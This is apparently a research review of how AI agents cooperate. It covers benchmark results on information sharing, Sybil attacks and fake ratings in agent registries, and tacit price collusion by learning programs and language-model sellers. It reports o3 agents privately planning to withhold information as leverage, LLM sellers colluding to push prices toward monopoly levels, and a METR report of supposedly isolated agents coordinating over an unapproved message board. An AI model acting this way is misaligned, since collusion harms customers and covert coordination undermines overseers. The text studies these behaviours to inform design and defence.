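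| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

General capability didn't predict performance in normal play (correlation of 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The weaker o3-mini did three times as well as o3 in normal play, but the two did about equally badly when software made the requests, which makes the contrast between them less clear.

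Yadav and colleagues treat low scores in that column as evidence of withholding. This is convincing for o3 but less so for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in normal play. Its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests instead, so the stream of automatic requests may have changed how it behaved.

The agents' private notes support the interpretation for o3. About 39% of its notes included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", even though the game had no market. Bargaining only slowed the group down, which shows that a habit can hinder cooperation as well as help it.

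Small changes helped some models a great deal. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the maximum, while spelling out when to request, send and submit raised it only to about 31%. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared. Hiding public messages, other agents' earnings and each agent's own earlier notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but lowered Claude's by 15%. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

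### How the ranking compares with people

CoopEval leaves out some of the levers with the strongest evidence in people. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately excluded cheap talk, recommendations from a third party, and games in which one player commits to a move first, because defecting still earns a higher payoff in each case. They also did not test peer punishment. Contracts did best among the levers tested, but the results don't show whether contracts would do better than free conversation or fines.

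Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, combined six decades of experiments on people. They compared 2,340 cooperation rates from different studies and, separately, 909 effects from studies that had changed a feature of the game and measured the result. They concluded that sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* gives these effects within studies, in standard deviations:

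| Change to the game | Effect on cooperation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding punishment | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Adding communication | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Adding rewards | 0.46 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
| Keeping the same partners | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.81 |
| Making groups larger | −0.35 | −0.49 to −0.21 |
| Increasing the conflict of interest | −0.49 | −0.63 to −0.35 |

The ranking of the strongest levers is uncertain. When Jin and colleagues compared cooperation rates across studies, communication came out ahead of sanctions. Balliet had also found a much larger effect of communication from a smaller set of studies. The estimate for keeping the same partners may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests some studies with weak effects are missing. Experiments also vary so widely that a new study of punishment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.64 to 1.84.

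These effects can't be compared directly with CoopEval's scores, because a standardised effect divides the change in average behaviour by how much individuals vary. A score of 0.80 for contracts among models and an effect of 0.60 for punishment among people, for example, don't show that contracts do more. Suppose a lever raises average contributions from 10 tokens to 13 out of 20. The standardised effect is 0.5 if contributions have a standard deviation of 6 tokens, but 3 if the players are near-identical copies of one model with a standard deviation of 1. On CoopEval's scale, both groups would move from 0.50 to 0.65.

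Another difference is that CoopEval's scores are based on earnings, which reflect costs, while Jin and colleagues' effects measure only cooperation. Alsobay and colleagues showed that punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer. Repeated play with the same partners is the only lever in both rankings, so comparing even the order of the levers shows little about how people and models differ.

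### Groups of dozens or hundreds

CoopEval's groups had at most three players. Willis and colleagues, who had models write strategies as code, tested much larger groups, though without any lever. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The table shows how close groups came to the best possible total payoff, on a scale from worst to best, once simulated users had copied one another's choices:

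| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold for avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The public goods result exaggerates the effect of group size because the multiplier stayed at 2. The return on each unit contributed therefore fell from 0.5 in groups of four to about 0.03 in groups of 64, making giving almost a pure loss. In the disaster game, each agent's benefit from reaching the threshold was the same in groups of any size, but results still got much worse as groups grew.

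Small groups can protect cooperators by chance. If half the population uses cooperative strategies, one in 16 random groups of four will contain only cooperators. Those groups do very well, so other agents copy their strategies. A group of 64 will almost never contain only cooperators, so nearly every cooperator shares a group with free riders who earn more.

Before any copying, the researchers also varied the share of cooperative strategies in groups of up to 256. In the public goods game, payoffs collapsed for Claude and GPT when that share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy had a selfish aim. But in the shared-resource game, Gemini's groups of 64 reached only half the best possible payoff when every strategy had a cooperative aim.

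Contracts may be harder to set up in larger groups too. CoopEval's contracts needed every player's signature. If each player independently signs 90% of the time, three players will all sign 73% of the time, but twelve will do so only 28%. People seem to have a similar problem. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let groups set up institutions such as sanctions or enforced commitments to cooperate, and found that groups of eight or twelve almost never succeeded.

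## False identities and collusion

In the experiments so far, each agent kept one identity, but in a real market an operator can copy, restart or rename an agent at almost no cost. Researchers also counted an institution as a success if the players earned more, but the players may earn more at the expense of people who aren't playing.

### When a new name pays

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models what happens when players can drop a bad record by taking a new name for free. Each round, random pairs from a large population play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

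Suppose first that names are permanent and everyone defects against a player who cheated in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 now but earns −1 instead of 1 in the next round. If α is 0.1, the cheater has a 90% chance of still being there for that round, so the expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain.

If names are free and everyone cooperates with newcomers, the cheat returns under a new name and loses nothing. Cheating and then discarding the name pays whenever

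gain from cheating > chance of staying × (an established name's next earnings − a new name's next earnings).

With a gain of 1 and a 90% chance of staying, an agent must therefore earn at least 1.11 less under a new name than under an established one. Communities can create this gap by requiring newcomers to cooperate with veterans, who may defect in return. If veterans always defected, the gap would be 1.9, so they need to defect in only about 58% of these meetings.

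These dues apply to honest newcomers too. The newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1, so the group loses 1 each time. Averaged over all players, the loss is α/(2−α) of what full cooperation would earn, where α is the share of players who leave each round. That is 5% if a tenth leave and 14% if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes.

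This could be a serious problem for agents that exist only for a single task. By the same formula, if more than about 38% of players leave each round, even constant dues can't deter cheating, because too few cheaters stay long enough to pay them.

### One operator with many names

An operator can also use many names at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows why this is hard to prevent without a trusted authority that checks identities. Without such an authority, the parties behind two names can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

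An operator with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass such tests as a thousand members. If the tests take place at different times, the operator can reuse the same computers and pass as any number. Existing members could vouch for new ones instead, but if a new member needs three vouches, an operator with three accepted names can vouch for as many more as it likes.

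In a vote among ten agents, an operator who adds eleven false names wins. The operator can also spread fines across those names so that no single one looks vindictive. The honest agents in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment outnumbered the two slanderers, but an operator with enough false names could outnumber the honest agents.

### What happened in open registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where anyone can list an AI agent and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October.

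Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to mid-May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
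| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This suggests that the same person or group controls the accounts but doesn't prove it, because a platform might fund accounts for unrelated customers. Still, at most 1.3% of ratings on any chain came with evidence of a payment or a completed task.

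Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The low ratings could be slander, or automated ratings that happened to be low. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether false ratings had lost anyone money. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, but a false rating there cost about 1/259 of that.

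### What each remedy costs

Fees and deposits make extra names expensive, but the same fee affects rich and poor players differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a rich player feels the loss of a token a hundredth as much as a poor player does. If players have a 10% chance of leaving each round, a fee would have to exceed 111 tokens to deter the rich player from cheating and buying a new name. A poor player would earn only about 10 tokens over an average stay, so the fee would keep honest poor players out. Xiong and colleagues suggest a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. Honest reviewers would get their money back, but somebody would have to judge the disputes.

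Zhang and colleagues limit the damage false names can do without trying to detect them. In AgentValve, each agent sets a limit on how much it will risk on each agent it trusts. A payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused credit connect the buyer to the seller. If honest agents extend a total of 20 units of credit to a fraudster's names, they can have at most 20 units at risk at any time, whether the fraudster has four names or 10,000. Bad feedback uses up the credit permanently.

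AgentValve still needs some trusted agents to start the network, as we would expect from Douceur's result. A new provider pays one of them a fee for its first credit, which is a form of dues. Approving a payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is a lot in a market where many agents have received less than a dollar in total.

Other proposals identify the person behind an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone. An intermediary could hold the person's identity and reveal it only if something goes wrong. The agent could also carry an identifier that covers any sub-agents it creates, so an operator couldn't hide a harmful task by dividing it among them.

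Chan and colleagues warn that weaker anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Attackers could steal identifiers or use leaked records to find valuable targets. Certificates of good behaviour can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of a privacy seal for websites, which found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

A record can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a fraudster could buy one with a good history. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that agents can't transfer. It also advises deployers to have an agent's credentials reconfirmed when its underlying model changes.

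Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise between anonymity and full identification. An issuer checks who each person is and gives them one permanent pseudonym per community. The issuer can sign the pseudonym without seeing it, using a technique called blind signatures. It knows who has a pseudonym but not which one, unless it can guess from the timing. For agents, the limit of one pseudonym per community would have to apply to each owner, because an owner can make any number of agents.

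| Remedy | Cost in privacy | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusting new names | None | Bad treatment until they build a record |
| Fee or deposit | Small, if people can pay anonymously | Shuts out people with little money |
| Limited credit between agents | In AgentValve, everyone can see who trusts whom | They need a sponsor or must pay a fee |
| One pseudonym per person | The issuer checks each person's identity | Shuts out people without accepted proof of identity |
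| Agent tied to a responsible person | Whoever holds the name could leak it or have to reveal it | Shuts out people without accepted proof, and those who can't risk exposure |

### Cartels among learning programs

Reliable identities make cooperation easier to sustain, but that cooperation may not benefit outsiders. Two shops that keep their prices high are cooperating in the sense used so far, because each could gain by undercutting the other, but both would lose if both did. Economists call this tacit collusion if the shops never made an agreement. Repetition, visible prices and the threat of retaliation can sustain it, just as similar conditions can sustain contributions to a common pot.

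*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can reach this outcome without communicating. The sellers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

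Bertrand and colleagues proved a related result in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023, presented at ICML in 2025). Under certain conditions, two Q-learners that start out always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov. A Pavlov player repeats its last action if it did well and switches if it did badly. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, it does well and defects again, while its exploited partner switches to defecting. Both then do badly, so both go back to cooperating.

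This result qualifies the earlier finding that independent learners drift towards defection in one-shot dilemmas. A learner that meets the same opponent repeatedly and remembers the last round can learn that defection leads to retaliation. The proof assumes that the learner plays against itself, but in experiments without that assumption, learners still cooperated most of the time.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that, in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

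### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long training, which limits their use by real sellers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models, which need no such training. In each run, two GPT-4 agents told to maximise long-run profit set prices for 300 rounds. They saw past prices and their own sales, but they couldn't communicate and didn't know the formula for demand. Each unit cost the seller 1. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

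The researchers tried two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Agents reminded that lower prices usually increase sales volume charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds. Agents warned against actions that would undermine profitability charged significantly more and earned close to the monopoly profit. When the researchers repeated the test of the warning prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

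Fear of a price war explains part of this. When Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices than it had originally. With a plan to undercut the competitor, it charged 0.038 less. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect on prices, although impatience should make collusion harder to sustain. But the instruction didn't specify how strong the preference should be, so the agents may have assumed a weak one.

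Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to four sellers, who could run on different models. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, and ran each kind of market 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the last column, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits:

| Sellers | Average price | Profit from collusion |
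|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

GPT-5 Nano's sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only for unusually high profits would miss this, even though customers were paying more than a monopolist would have charged.

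Mixing models did not reliably protect customers from collusion. As a group, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although the market with one of each model was. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than expected from their members' single-model markets, but these differences were not significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

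Retaliation seems to have mattered less here than in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both groups lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then mostly stopped. After that, they cut prices in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. High opening prices and a reluctance to change them may therefore explain much of the collusion, and removing the means of retaliation might not end it.

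Some members of these cartels also free-rode on others. Gemini tended to charge the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents lower and took some of its customers. Of these three, Gemini earned the least in mixed markets and DeepSeek the most. A law that penalised whichever seller led prices up would therefore not penalise the sellers that gained most.

### Whose welfare counts

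One objection is that cooperation is not good in itself, so a lever that helps agents cooperate may only help them do harm. This objection applies beyond prices. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated over an unapproved message board. Normalised efficiency, the scale used to compare levers, can't be used to answer this objection because it measures only the players' earnings.

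Lee's market shows how much difference this makes. These figures, calculated from Lee's demand formula, are for 1,000 potential customers in one round. Customer surplus is the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of the four sellers | 326 | 804 | +478 |
| Customer surplus | 1,020 | 360 | −660 |
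| Total | 1,346 | 1,164 | −182 |

On a scale of sellers' profits, the monopoly price is a complete success, with a score of 1. Counting customers as well turns it into a loss. A designer could make this choice explicit by maximising

players' earnings + w × outsiders' earnings,

where w is the weight given to outsiders. In this market, collusion raises the result only if w is below 478/660, or about 0.72. Even a designer who cares somewhat more about the sellers than about their customers should therefore want to prevent it.

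The designer also has to decide whom to count. If each agent counted separately, an operator could give its own interests more weight by making copies. Counting the people the agents serve or affect avoids this, but requires knowing which agents belong to whom. That again raises the privacy problems of identification.

Designers could also make it harder for sellers to cooperate, for example by hiding their prices from each other or blocking private messages between them. Hiding prices from customers too would make shopping around harder. Another option is an outside enforcer that acts against the cartel. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which telling agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The enforcer must answer to someone other than the sellers, who would gain by bribing it.

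Customers could in principle solve the problem with a contract. They lose 660 from collusion and the sellers gain 478, so customers could pay the sellers 500 to keep prices competitive and still be 160 better off. But each of the 1,000 customers would get the lower price whether or not they contributed to the payment, so they would face their own public goods game, in a much larger group than the four sellers.
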